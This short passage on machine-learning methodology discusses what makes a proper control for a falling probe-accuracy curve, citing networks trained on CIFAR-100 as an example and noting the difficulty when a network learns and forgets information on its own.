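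The right control for a falling probe curve is an otherwise identical network that never learned the information. This is easiest to build when the researcher decides what the network learns early on. For example, only some of Kleinman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks first trained on the 100 classes, so retraining them all on those classes would test whether the early training had left anything useful behind. When a network picks up and loses a detail by itself, no such control exists. A run whose settings prevent the early rise in probe accuracy could be a substitute, but those settings may also change how quickly the network learns.
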